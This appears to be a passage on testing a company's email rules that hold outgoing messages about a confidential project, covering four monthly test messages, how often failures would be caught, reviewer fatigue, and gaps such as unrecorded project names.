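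Once a month, and after every renaming or upgrade, a program sends four test messages to an outside mailbox that the company owns.

| Test message | Correct result |
|---|---|
| From outside the team, with the project's current name in the text | Held because of the name |
| From outside the team, with a labelled test file but no project name | Held because of the number |
| From a team account to an unapproved address, with no name or file | Held by default |
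| From outside the team, about something else | Delivered |

The first two messages come from outside the team because the default would hold them if they came from inside, even with the name and number checks both broken. The program also confirms the reason for each hold. The fourth message shows that mail is getting through, since a server that had stopped sending anything would pass the other three tests.

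If a check breaks completely at a random time, the monthly test will find the fault after about 15 days on average. To look for partial failures, the program can also send 29 different messages based on a random selection of the project's internal mail, with the confidential details replaced. Only a few of the roughly 800 messages a month that the team's default sends for review will be about the project, so the reviewers may get used to approving everything. The company could leave some test messages in the queue to see whether the reviewers reject them.

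The tests take the project's current name from the register, so they will pass if nobody has recorded the new name. The company can make this less likely by having the register create the project's folder and mailing list, so that employees have to enter a new name there first. An employee who photographs a drawing and sends it from a private phone will still get past the rule, because the message never reaches the company's server.
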